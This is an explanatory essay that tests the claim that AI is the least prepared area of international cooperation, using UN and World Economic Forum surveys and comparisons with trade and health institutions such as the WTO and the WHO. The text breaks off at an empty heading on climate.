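# Global governance of AI: why it is called the least prepared area of international cooperation, and what a framework would need

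## Who says the world is least prepared to govern AI, and what would being prepared mean?

Global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means the rules, institutions and habits that states, companies and international bodies use to handle the problems AI raises across borders, with no world government to direct them. Diplomats have worked on parts of it since 2014, when talks on autonomous weapons opened at the United Nations (UN). In January 2026 the president of Singapore, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, called AI governance the area of international cooperation where the world is least prepared.

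Tharman, an economist and former finance minister, holds a largely ceremonial office. Singapore's prime minister and cabinet set its foreign policy, so his remark committed nobody to anything. But its comparison of AI with trade, health and climate can be tested.

### The remark at Davos

Tharman was talking to Ian Bremmer, who founded the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, in an interview for Bremmer's programme *GZERO World* at the World Economic Forum, the yearly gathering of politicians and executives in Davos, Switzerland. Ng (2026), in *S’pore to face AI challenge sooner than many other countries*, dates the conversation to 20 January and the broadcast to 1 February. (The official transcript has 20 January in its dateline and 21 January in its title.)

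In *AI, the Challenge of Mass Prosperity, and Global Disorder*, Tharman (2026) called AI "the area where we are least prepared" and said its governance should let countries benefit from AI while guarding against the worst risks. He was replying to Bremmer, who had objected that the most powerful states, above all the United States, were undermining the rules that smaller countries want. Tharman argued that most countries still want common rules and have begun to form coalitions to get them. His evidence came from trade. The European Union and Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, had negotiated for about 30 years, then moved quickly after new American tariffs in April 2025. Members of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, had begun talking with the EU and Southeast Asian states. He said health and climate needed the same kind of effort, but gave no examples.

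Tharman made the famous claim in half a sentence, in an answer about something else. He put AI behind trade, health and climate, but offered no measure of preparedness and did not rank the other fields. He also left out security, although Bremmer said a moment later that he saw far less rule-making in security than in trade. Tharman did not say whether AI is also behind arms control, only that it is harder to govern, because states did not develop or monopolise it, it moves faster than they can follow, and algorithms cannot be counted as nuclear warheads can.

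People who agree that the world must rule out "the worst" may have quite different risks in mind. Tharman named three of the worst risks, and Ng's report lists the same ones: nuclear war driven by AI, runaway misinformation, and cyberwarfare by non-state groups. Three months earlier, in *An Era of Possibility*, his Per Jacobsson Lecture at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) on 15 October 2025, Tharman (2025) had given a different list: AI-powered scams and hacks, misinformation, bioweapons that AI helps to design, and autonomous warfare without agreed rules. Neither list includes people losing control of an AI system altogether, which Singapore's foreign minister put first when he addressed the UN in September 2026.

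Tharman argued his case more fully in the lecture than in the interview. He called governing AI "probably the most complex collective action challenge we have". In a collective action problem, everyone gains if all contribute, but each gains more by leaving the work to others. He proposed an independent body of scientists to track the field and advise governments, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and noted that the UN had just agreed to set one up. He wanted coalitions of countries to start on rules without waiting for everyone. He also thought that the United States and China, despite their rivalry, share an interest in compatible safety standards for AI in hospitals and transport, and in avoiding a war set off by AI. He said that experts predict a very wide range of outcomes, and that if countries wait to find out which one is coming, they will act too late. A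 weakness in this argument is that rules written before anyone knows the danger may target the wrong one. Tharman partly conceded this, saying that nobody can pre-empt all the risks.

Other officials have made related complaints. Two days before the lecture, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, discussed the fund's index of how ready countries are for AI, which covers infrastructure, labour and skills, innovation, and regulation and ethics. She said the world was "falling shortest" on regulation and ethics, according to Shalal's *IMF’s Georgieva says countries lack regulatory, ethical foundation for AI* (2025). Her claim differs from Tharman's because the index grades countries one by one, and well-regulated countries could still lack any agreement between them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, came closer to Tharman's claim in November 2026, when he told the Security Council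 that AI is reshaping economies, societies and security faster than institutions can adapt, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). None of these speakers is disinterested. Small trading states like Tharman's depend on common rules, and Guterres leads the organisation that would house many of the new ones. Their agreement shows that the worry is widespread among officials in such posts, but it does not measure how prepared the world is.

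### The terms of the debate

In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) define their subject as a process that accommodates diverse interests across borders, without a single sovereign authority, so that states and others can act together to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. The lack of a sovereign authority matters most in practice, because governments that sign a treaty have no equivalent of national police to enforce it and must rely on one another's consent and whatever pressure they can apply.

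Cooperation is *multilateral* when many states act under common rules, usually open to all. It is *plurilateral* when a smaller group of willing states acts first, often allowing others to join. Trade shows why states might want a smaller group. The World Trade Organization decides by consensus, which Tharman in his lecture called a recipe for paralysis. He recommended "pathfinder multilateralism", in which a coalition agrees on rules for, say, digital commerce, and the wider membership adopts them later. He wants something similar for AI.

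A *regime* is the body of rules and institutions that governs one subject, such as trade or nuclear materials. When several institutions partly overlap on one subject and none is in charge of the others, scholars call them a *regime complex*. Roberts and colleagues describe AI governance as a weak regime complex, in which a few institutions draw on each other's work but most work independently.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the systems it covers change as the technology advances. *Compute* is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. Because chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship and install, compute comes up in discussions of how to check what a state or company is doing.

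### Three readings of "least prepared"

"Least prepared" could mean that AI has fewer institutions than any other area of international cooperation. This reading is the easiest to check, and the evidence seems to count against it. By early 2024 Roberts and colleagues could already list the UN talks on autonomous weapons, principles from the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the G20, a recommendation on ethics from the UN's cultural agency UNESCO, a G7 process, a study group of the BRICS countries, a draft convention at the Council of Europe and several new bodies. The claim is more plausible if one counts only institutions that can bind their members. In the lecture Tharman said that there were no multilateral agreements on AI safety.

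"Least prepared" could also mean that cooperation on AI has the weakest results. All 193 member states of UNESCO adopted its recommendation in 2021, yet Roberts and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of them had worked with the agency on the policy tools it proposed, and those that did nothing faced no consequences. They also note that every G20 member supports the group's principle of fairness, but members apply it differently. For facial recognition, it involves a ban in the European Union, while China, citing social stability, permits systems that recognise ethnicity. This is good evidence that many initiatives have achieved little, but ranking AI last would require a comparison with areas such as climate and health, where countries have also broken promises. That comparison would need a definition of a result, since a year without an AI disaster might be due to good rules or to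 luck.

The phrase could instead mean that AI has the widest gap between danger and readiness. A field with hardly any institutions may be prepared well enough if little can go wrong in it, while a field with dozens may be badly prepared if the danger grows faster than they do, which is roughly what Guterres told the Security Council. But this reading depends partly on an estimate of danger, and informed people disagree enormously about that. Tharman himself speaks of an "optimism gap" between AI's boosters and its doomsters. People looking at the same institutions will find the gap between danger and readiness modest if they expect AI to develop like earlier software, and frightening if they expect machines that design pathogens.

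Tharman most likely meant the gap between the risks of AI and the governance in place to handle them. Being prepared means being prepared for something, his sentence names the worst risks, and he argues in the lecture from the range of possible outcomes. But he also spoke of "developing" global governance of AI, which suggests he may partly have meant that little of it exists yet. Surveys of experts can test his claim only to the extent that their questions distinguish these two meanings.

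### Six functions

A measure of readiness has to work for fields as different as trade and disease. Checking whether anyone does the jobs that cooperation requires is more useful than counting treaties. Six jobs make up most of that work.

| Function | What it means between states | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Governments work from the same assessment of what is happening and how bad it could get | Two neighbours read the same flood gauge before they argue about a wall |
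| Agreed rules | States settle in advance what everyone must do and what nobody may do; a *red line* is a rule that forbids a use or behaviour outright | Red means stop, whoever is driving |
| Checking of compliance, or *verification* | Inspectors or instruments establish whether a state or company keeps its commitment | A hygiene inspector opens the restaurant's fridge |
| Warning and emergency response | Whoever sees trouble first tells the others, and somebody has the duty and the means to act | A smoke alarm, and a fire brigade to answer it |
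| Settling of disputes and enforcement | A third party decides who is right, and ignoring the decision has a price | A referee awards a penalty and can send a player off |
| Finance for poorer members | Members who cannot afford to take part receive money, equipment or training | Owners in a block of flats split the cost of a fire door for a neighbour who cannot pay |

The functions depend on one another. Inspectors need a rule to inspect against, and a warning system fails if its members disagree about what counts as an incident. Finance can benefit more than the countries that receive it, because a country that cannot test an AI system or secure its networks is a weak point for its neighbours too. One institution may perform several functions, and some functions may go unperformed even when there are many institutions.

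Governments have begun to ask for most of these things for AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on 21 September, signed by leaders and ministers of 20 countries, including Singapore's prime minister, and by the president of the European Commission. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories want common standards, shared reporting of serious safety incidents, and access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in every region. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The call therefore covers evidence, rules, checking and warning in some form, but it has no provision for settling disputes or for penalties. It promises poorer countries access to expertise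 but does not say who would pay.

Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves the details for later; the UN's climate treaty is the usual example. Balakrishnan compared agreed rules to traffic lights, which people understand the same way in New York, Beijing, Moscow and Singapore. He mentioned two possible models for an institution: the International Telecommunication Union, which looks after global telecommunications, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology. The two do very different work, and the choice between them is largely about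 how much checking states will accept.

### The double aim

Tharman's sentence gave governance two purposes, avoiding danger and securing gains, and the second is easy to overlook. With too few rules, the world may suffer an irreversible disaster. But a framework can also fail by keeping people from benefiting from AI. Badly made rules would do this, such as a safety test so expensive that only the largest companies can afford it, or a requirement written for chatbots that a hospital must apply to software that reads X-rays. Excluding countries would have the same effect. Georgieva was "quite worried" that low-income countries are falling further behind in readiness for AI, and Guterres complained that most states have had little say in technologies that will shape their futures. The signatories of the September call therefore want stronger oversight that does not widen the gap in access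 to AI's benefits.

Tharman (2025) addressed this problem well before Davos, in *Governing AI*, a speech to a technology conference in Singapore in May 2025. He said that AI would very likely be "both hero and villain", and considered three ways of dealing with that. He thought competition alone would not be enough, because companies racing towards artificial general intelligence (a system with something like the full range of human mental abilities) put speed before safety, and rival states have similar incentives. He took the idea of slowing all AI development more seriously than politicians usually do, saying it would be no huge setback for humanity if superintelligence took thirty years to arrive instead of twenty. But he rejected the idea as unrealistic, because every sector and region needs different rules, consensus on all of them is extraordinarily hard to reach, and somebody will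 always take advantage of the others' restraint. He preferred to encourage and regulate AI together, sector by sector, where it can do most good, starting with healthcare. Singapore's healthcare guidelines require developers to get feedback from clinicians and patients.

He opposes a slowdown mainly because he doubts it could be done, and says little about what would be lost. Balakrishnan made a similar argument in 2026, when he said it was too late for a halt because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. If governments could reliably detect cheating, much of this objection would no longer apply, so verification matters even to people who have already made up their minds about how fast AI should develop.

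Balakrishnan also denied that the two aims conflict. A fast car needs good brakes, he said, and rules give people the confidence to move faster. That is plausible where distrust holds a technology back. Patients, for example, will accept a diagnostic tool sooner if they know someone independent has tested it. Guterres cited aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that people trust because governments held their makers to account. Nuclear energy is a weak example, since Germany and Italy closed their reactors despite strict regulation. And for a company whose product waits months for an examiner, the rules only cause delay.

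At Davos, Tharman said governments can achieve something if they are realistic and try to guard "only against the worst", and that the United States and China have enough common interest "to rule out the worst while you compete over the best". This narrower goal makes agreement on dangers easier to imagine, but forbidding a technology's worst uses is not enough to share its benefits among countries. Tharman's own example was drug discovery, where he wanted the two powers to spread what works as widely and cheaply as possible. That would require active cooperation in a field where both are trying to win.

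## Do expert surveys rank AI as the weakest area of international cooperation?

Of the surveys on how ready the world is for different dangers, only the oldest ranks AI last, and the World Economic Forum ran it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Two later United Nations surveys rank AI among the weak areas but not last. In the earlier of the two, AI's score is so close to the average for all risks that the difference could be due to chance.

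### The first UN survey

The United Nations (2024) published its first *Global Risk Report* in July 2025, using answers it had collected between February and May 2024. Just over 1,100 officials, UN staff, business people, campaigners, academics and professional risk analysts in 136 countries rated 28 risks for likelihood and severity. Each person then received five of the risks at random and judged how able multilateral institutions were to identify each one before it became a serious threat, to make it less likely, and to limit the damage if it happened anyway. Answers ranged from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very able"), and the overall preparedness score is the average of the three answers.

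| Risk | Identifying it | Making it less likely | Limiting the damage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space-based events | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| AI and frontier technology | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| New pandemic | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Average of all 28 risks | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Economic fragmentation | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
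| Climate change inaction | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

AI ranks eighth from the bottom of the full list, tied with geoengineering disasters and the concentration of power through technology. Five risks score lower: space-based events (such as solar storms and asteroid impacts), cybersecurity breakdown, the spread of criminal and terrorist groups, misinformation, and the failure of states to perform their basic functions. The survey therefore supports calling AI one of the least prepared areas, but not the least prepared.

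Tharman, however, compared AI only with trade, health and climate, and AI does score below all three in the survey. Climate has the highest score of all, while a new pandemic scores only a tenth of a point above AI. The survey has no row for trade itself, but the two nearest risks, economic fragmentation and supply chain collapse, score 4.4 and 4.3, both above AI.

The UN defined the climate risk as *inaction* on climate change, so respondents were, strictly speaking, judging how well institutions can spot and prevent a failure to act, though many probably had climate diplomacy as a whole in mind. The same respondents rated climate inaction the most important risk on the list, and 70% said it was already doing serious harm, so the high preparedness score for climate does not mean that cooperation has worked.

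### Where AI falls shortest

AI's shortfall is almost entirely in risk identification, where it scores half a point below average and only space, cybersecurity and geoengineering score lower. It is a tenth of a point below average on making the risk less likely, and not below average on limiting the damage. Climate leads AI by 1.3 points on identification but only 0.3 on limiting damage. The report attributes the general strength in identification to good global data and to forums such as those for climate, and describes the frameworks for AI and several other newer risks as underdeveloped.

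In terms of the six functions, respondents saw the clearest weakness in shared evidence and early warning. But the UN did not ask about inspections, dispute settlement or money for poorer countries, so a field could lack all three and still score well.

The average score for limiting AI's damage is hard to take at face value because it is higher than the scores for weapons of mass destruction (3.8) and large-scale war (4.0), fields in which states have had treaties and emergency procedures for decades. In early 2024, no international body was responsible for responding to an AI disaster. Respondents may have been rating the UN's general ability to organise relief, or just guessing.

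### How much weight the scores can bear

Each person rated only five risks, so each preparedness score rests on at most about 200 ratings. The report gives no margins of error, but a rough estimate is possible. Ratings on a seven-point scale commonly have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so with 200 ratings the margin of error on an average would be 1.96 × 1.5 ÷ √200, or about 0.2 points either way. Two scores would have to differ by about 0.3 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. AI is thus clearly behind climate and ahead of space-based events, but its order relative to pandemics, cybersecurity or the average risk is uncertain.

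The sample also has problems. Europe and North America supplied 46% of the respondents, while central, southern, eastern and south-eastern Asia, where more than half of humanity lives, supplied 15%. Only 83 respondents represented governments. A computer assigned the risks at random, so respondents were not necessarily experts in the risks they scored. A specialist in banking risk might have rated AI while a specialist in AI rated pollution.

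AI's rank also depends heavily on what counts as AI. The UN's AI category covers harmful effects of AI and related technologies, with inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples. Tharman's worst cases at Davos included runaway misinformation and cyberwarfare, which the UN scored separately and lower. Counting those as AI problems would place AI nearer the bottom. Technology was also the weakest of the UN's risk groups in 2024. Its four risks averaged about 4.05, while the averages for the political, societal, environmental and economic groups ranged from 4.25 to 4.44. AI's score was typical of the technology group.

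The question is also limited to *multilateral* institutions, so a respondent who took it literally would have to ignore an excellent joint programme for testing AI models if only a handful of countries ran it. This matters for Tharman's claim because he expects coalitions of willing countries to do much of the early work.

### Importance and "Global Vulnerabilities"

AI ranked 17th of 28 risks for importance, a measure that combines likelihood and severity. It scored 31.0, compared with 37.2 for climate inaction and 23.4 for space-based events. 42% of respondents expected AI to seriously harm a large part of humanity in one to seven years, the highest share for any risk in that period, followed by new pandemics at 41%. This does not mean that respondents feared AI most, because the share leaves out those who said a risk was already doing such harm, as 84% did for misinformation.

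The paper then plots the 28 risks by importance and preparedness, and classes 11 that are both important and poorly prepared for as "Global Vulnerabilities". AI is one of them, in a technological cluster with cybersecurity and the concentration of power. Space-based events are not, because respondents rated them the least important risk, although they also rated institutions least prepared for them. This comparison comes closest in the survey to testing whether AI has a wide gap between danger and readiness, and it makes AI a stronger candidate for the weakest area of cooperation than the preparedness ranking alone does.

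Still, the list is partly a matter of judgement. The report states no cut-off, and its choices do not follow strictly from the scores. Technology-driven concentration of power is on the list, with scores of 30.8 for importance and 4.1 for preparedness. The spread of criminal and terrorist groups has the same importance score and a worse preparedness score, 3.9, yet the report leaves it out. Large-scale pollution is on the list even though its preparedness score, 4.6, is one of the highest in the survey. AI's inclusion therefore shows that the report treats it as a priority, but not that AI has the widest gap.

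### The second UN survey

The UN released its second report on 15 September, ahead of its December 2026 deadline. The UN says 1,300 people in 155 countries responded to the survey. They answered between 19 February and 24 April, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026), so Tharman could not have been drawing on their answers when he spoke in January.

Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that AI has slipped to 24th of 28 for preparedness, fifth from the bottom. Concentration of power through technology ranks 22nd, cybersecurity breakdown 26th and geoengineering disasters 27th. Respondents again considered the multilateral system least prepared for technological risks as a group. If "AI" loosely means new technology, as it often does when politicians use the word, this is good support for Tharman's claim.

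The support is weaker for AI in the narrower sense, because a ranking doesn't show how close the scores are. In 2024, the risk three places below AI differed from it by only a tenth of a point. Some changes in rank may also reflect the news. Large-scale war had an average preparedness score in 2024 and is now among the six risks for which respondents think institutions are least ready, according to *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a UN story reprinted by allAfrica. Pandemics dropped out of the ten leading risks in every region, although nothing suggests that viruses have become less dangerous. According to the survey report, risks that slide down the list may only have become less visible.

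The reverse could be happening to AI. Concern about it rose sharply between the two surveys, and AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America. AI's rank fell even though the UN had agreed in the meantime to set up a scientific panel on AI, which should have helped with identification, an area respondents had marked down in 2024. Perhaps respondents thought the technology had moved faster than the institutions, a complaint Guterres later made to the Security Council. They may equally have heard more about AI's dangers than about the panel.

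### The survey that put AI last

The strongest support for Tharman's claim comes from the World Economic Forum, which hosted his interview. In its survey for *The Global Risks Report 2022* (2022), the Forum asked respondents whether international efforts in 15 areas had not started, were in early development, were established or were effective. Diplomatic Courier, a magazine on world affairs, reported that 90% said efforts on AI had not started or were in early development, while 1% called them effective. The Forum's ranking supports the claim, as does the comparison with trade facilitation (making it easier to move goods across borders), which had the best result, although only 12% called those efforts effective.

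Of the respondents, 76% placed efforts on space exploitation in the two lowest categories. *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022), an article on the survey, gives a figure of 77% for climate. This seems inconsistent with the Forum's executive summary, which lists AI, space, cross-border cyberattacks and misinformation, and migration as the four areas falling furthest short, and does not mention climate. Even if 77% is correct, it is 13 percentage points lower than the figure for AI. Large majorities described efforts on weapons of mass destruction as established or effective, so in 2021 AI also ranked below at least one part of the security field that Tharman left out.

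The two organisations probably got such different results because they asked different questions. The Forum asked how far efforts had advanced, so somebody who had never heard of a working international arrangement for AI could answer "not started". The UN asked how able institutions were, which invites respondents to judge the UN system in general and pulls the ratings for every risk towards the middle of the scale. The Forum's question is the better test of whether cooperation on AI exists and works, but its results are five years old, and most of the diplomacy on general-purpose AI came later. They show that AI was among the least advanced areas of cooperation at the time, but newer evidence is needed to tell whether it still is.

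### Surveys of worry and an index of cooperation

The World Economic Forum's latest survey cannot settle the question, because it ranks risks by expected severity, not by readiness to deal with them. In *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), published six days before Tharman's interview, more than 1,300 experts ranked harmful outcomes of AI 30th among risks over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. High concern does not imply low readiness, since climate inaction ranked highest for both importance and preparedness in the UN's first survey.

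An index that scored cooperation in each field by what countries do, rather than what people think, would be a better test. *The Global Cooperation Barometer 2026* (2026), which the World Economic Forum compiles with the consultancy McKinsey, comes closest. It tracks 41 indicators in five fields (trade and capital, technology, climate, health, and peace and security) and sets each at 1 for 2020. Cooperation on technology rose by about 3% in 2024.

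That figure measures almost nothing about AI governance, which has no score of its own. The technology indicators include data flows, trade in IT services, foreign students, patent applications and the price of lithium-ion batteries. The barometer is designed to exclude commitments that exist only on paper, so a new AI treaty would not change the score until it affected one of those indicators. Every field is set to 1 in 2020, so the barometer can show whether cooperation in a field has grown or shrunk since then, but not whether one field has more cooperation than another.

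The Forum also asked 171 members of its expert councils how cooperation had changed during 2025. Of the five fields, technology got the most negative answers, with 87% seeing less cooperation than the year before, compared with 85% for trade. The 799 business executives in a parallel survey were much less troubled by technology than by trade, but the Forum had asked them a different question, whether their companies found it harder to operate. The experts' pessimism fits the tightening controls on advanced technology, especially between the United States and China. But their answers describe how cooperation changed, not how much of it remains, and cooperation in a field can decline quickly from a high level.

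Peace and security performs worst on the barometer's own indicators, with every measure below its level before the COVID-19 pandemic. Wars have become more numerous, and peacekeeping has shrunk. If "least prepared" refers to the results of cooperation, the case for ranking security last is at least as strong as the case for ranking AI last.

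## What do trade, health and climate cooperation have that AI cooperation lacks?

The surveys record opinions of international institutions, but what those institutions can do depends on their legal powers, money and staff, which are easier to check. None of the three fields that Tharman compared with AI performs all six functions well. Trade has the most exact rules and a procedure for ruling on disputes, health has the best alarm system, and climate has the most thorough shared evidence. In all three fields, most countries have joined the same binding agreements, while AI has no comparable agreement.

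| Field | Main bodies and agreements | Members | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), in effect from 1948; World Trade Organization (WTO), 1995 | 166 | 204.9 million Swiss francs approved for 2026 |
| Health | World Health Organization (WHO), 1948; International Health Regulations, current version in force since 2007 | 194 in the WHO before the United States left; 196 under the regulations in 2025 | $4.2 billion for 2026–27 |
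| Climate | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 1988; UN climate convention, 1992; Paris Agreement, 2015 | 195 in the IPCC, 198 in the convention and 195 in the Paris Agreement, before American withdrawals | €81.5 million core budget for the convention's secretariat, 2026–27 |

### Trade

Twenty-three countries signed the GATT in 1947, with the tariff wars of the 1930s in mind. Most of the system still depends on two promises. Each member promises to keep its tariff on each product at or below a ceiling it has set, called a bound rate. Each member also promises to treat all the others equally, which trade lawyers call most-favoured-nation treatment. A country that cuts its duty on Japanese bicycles must therefore cut it for Kenyan ones too, unless a free-trade agreement or another exception applies. The WTO took over the GATT's rules in 1995 and added rules on services and intellectual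 property.

WTO members report their own new measures and question one another about them in committee, and the WTO has no inspectors. In Trade β Blog's *Why a stronger WTO is needed for a stable and prosperous world* (2026), the trade scholar Robert Wolfe counts 6,468 such notifications in 2025. Committee talks sometimes resolve a dispute without a lawsuit. Members reported 35% of the 241 concerns they raised in the WTO's goods council between 1995 and May 2026 as fully or partly resolved, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). Self-reporting works badly when a government prefers not to disclose its measures. Wolfe's example is China, whose subsidies are opaque and, by many accounts, escape the current rules.

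A government can sue another at the World Trade Organization (WTO). It first asks for consultations and, if these fail, for a panel of independent experts. The panel's recommendations become binding once the members adopt them, according to *WTO dispute settlement* by the German economics ministry (BMWK). The losing country could block adoption under the GATT, but in the WTO adoption goes ahead unless every member, including the winner, opposes it. According to the WTO, a first ruling should normally take about a year, and an appealed case 15 months.

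A current case shows the early stages of a WTO dispute. In 2026 the United States put extra duties of 25% and 12.5% on Brazilian goods, with some exemptions. Brazil held consultations with the United States on 25 September, but they didn't settle the dispute, and Brazil asked for a panel on 24 November. The United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A member can block a panel this way only once, so if Brazil asks again, the panel will go ahead unless all members agree to stop it.

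Under WTO rules, if a country loses a dispute and does not comply, the winner may ask the other members for permission to retaliate by restricting imports from that country, up to the value of the trade that the offending measure affected. This is the strongest enforcement in any of the three fields, but its effect depends on who is retaliating. Robert Howse, in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, recalls that the European Commission endured years of retaliation over bananas and hormones without complying. Antigua won permission to suspend American intellectual property rights in a dispute over internet gambling, but never found a way to use it.

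Since December 2019 the WTO's dispute procedure has also lacked its last stage, the appeal. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, from Japan's trade ministry, describes a standing court of seven members, three of whom heard each appeal. The United States blocked new appointments as terms ran out, until one member remained and then, in 2020, none. American governments of both parties have complained that the court invented rights and obligations that WTO members never agreed to. In November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 WTO members, presented the 102nd proposal to fill the seats, and the United States refused again.

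A losing government can therefore keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a court with no judges. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* calls these appeals to "the void". By 2023 more than two dozen WTO members, including China, Japan and the European Union but not the United States, had agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead. Panels still hear cases, and their findings still affect negotiations. China and Türkiye, for instance, have repeatedly asked the WTO to put off adopting a July 2026 report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles while they look for a settlement.

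Governments now bring fewer complaints to the WTO. New complaints fell from an average of 19 a year in 2010–19 to 8.5 a year in 2020–25, according to the *Global Trade Update (March 2026)* from UNCTAD (2026), the UN's trade and development body. The annual number rose from 10 in 2024 to 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). Lost confidence in the procedure seems a likelier reason for the decline than better compliance, because trade restrictions in force covered a record 21.3% of world imports in mid-2026 (WTO, 2026). Comerma (2026) also notes in *Litigating Rivalry* that governments sue only when they expect enough in return to make it worthwhile, so the number of disputes has never shown how often countries break the rules.

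The WTO's dispute procedure also lets a small state take a superpower before independent judges without first getting the superpower's consent, which few other institutions allow. According to Comerma's data, WTO members brought 327 disputes against the United States, the European Union, China and Russia between 1995 and September 2025. The United States was the target in 165, and about two-thirds of those came from members other than the EU and China.

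The trade system has little beyond monitoring reports for warning and emergencies. Howse notes that a dispute over export bans on masks and medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic could have taken up to three years, far beyond the official timetable. Help for poorer members is also patchy. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law gives them lawyers and says it has assisted in 74 disputes, about 20% of all those since it opened. Yet according to UNCTAD, the least developed countries' share of world exports rose only from 1.0% in 2010 to 1.1% in 2024, against a UN target of 2% by 2030.

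World trade has grown almost 50-fold under the GATT and WTO, according to the WTO's annual report (summarised in Jiao, 2026, *世贸组织报告：多边贸易体制正面临最严重挑战*). Container ships and China's industrialisation contributed much to that growth. The share of goods trade that still moves on equal-treatment terms, about 72% in early 2026, is better evidence that the rules themselves matter. But eTrade for all puts that share at 80% in 2024, which means it fell a lot in under two years.

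The United States has stayed in the WTO, but by early 2026 it had fallen at least a year behind on its dues. The Express Tribune's *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears* reports that the secretariat planned to spend 183.4 million francs in 2026 instead of the approved 204.9 million. *The World Trade Organization at a Crossroads* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a ministerial conference in March failed to bridge the members' differences. Members have proposals for loosening the consensus rule. Tharman listed one from Singapore and one from China, which would have members not block a decision that most want and that leaves nobody worse off. Wolfe doubts that any will pass, because members would have to agree by consensus to loosen the rule, and Wolfe predicts they never will.

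### Health

Governments first met to coordinate quarantines in 1851 but did not agree on a convention until 1892. The WHO, founded in 1948, inherited this work. Its main legal instrument, the International Health Regulations, requires states to watch for outbreaks and report them. The older regulations covered only a few diseases, such as cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO members asked for a broader version in 1995. They finished it in 2005, after the respiratory disease SARS had killed nearly 800 people by 2003 and frightened governments into agreeing.

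The 2005 text tells officials what to report without naming every disease in advance. When doctors find something worrying, the national authorities have 48 hours to assess it against four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

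If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, must be reported in every case. The WHO can also act on news reports or tips from doctors. It asks the government concerned to confirm them and give a first reply within 24 hours. If the government will not cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

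After hearing a committee of outside experts, the WHO's director-general then decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The declaration comes with temporary recommendations, such as border screening. These lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them. Between 2009 and 2024 the WHO declared eight such emergencies, for influenza, polio, Ebola (twice), Zika, COVID-19 and mpox (twice). Amendments that took effect in September 2025 add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", and create a committee of member states to follow up on how countries carry out the regulations. The United States rejected the amendments.

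Checking and enforcement are much weaker than the system for raising the alarm. Countries grade their own readiness every year and may invite foreign experts to examine it, but the WHO cannot send inspectors to a country that refuses them. Disputes between states go to arbitration only if both accept it, and a government that hides an outbreak faces no fixed penalty. Governments have reasons to hide outbreaks, since a country that reports one can lose tourists and export orders within days. The regulations ask other countries not to overreact, but many do. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and dozens of countries stopped flights from southern Africa.

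The WHO's greatest success was the eradication of smallpox. In 1967, when the WHO stepped up its campaign, the disease infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last natural case came in 1977. Although this was during the Cold War, the Soviet Union had proposed the campaign and donated vaccine, and an American directed it. But smallpox was unusually suited to eradication because it had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognise, and a single vaccine dose gave lasting protection.

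During the COVID-19 pandemic, the international warning system worked better than the response. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, when it knew of fewer than 100 cases and no deaths outside China, but many governments did little until March. The WHO later estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. Vaccine sharing also went badly. The WHO wanted every country to vaccinate 40% of its people by the end of 2021, but 92 of its 194 members missed the target, most of them poor countries that had not received enough doses in time.

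The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025, is meant to prevent a repeat. Under its central bargain, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. In committee, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. But the members left the details of the exchange to an annex, with a target date of May 2026. No state can sign the agreement until the members adopt the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

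The United States, which had been the WHO's largest contributor, left on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice, with about $260 million in dues unpaid. The WHO's members had already cut the 2026–27 budget to $4.2 billion, a fifth below the first proposal, and late in 2025 the organisation expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by the middle of 2026. Members also agreed to raise their fees by 20%, which makes the WHO a little less dependent on voluntary donations. But the WHO's alarm system depends on wide coverage, and the country with the largest health research budget is no longer a member.

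### Climate

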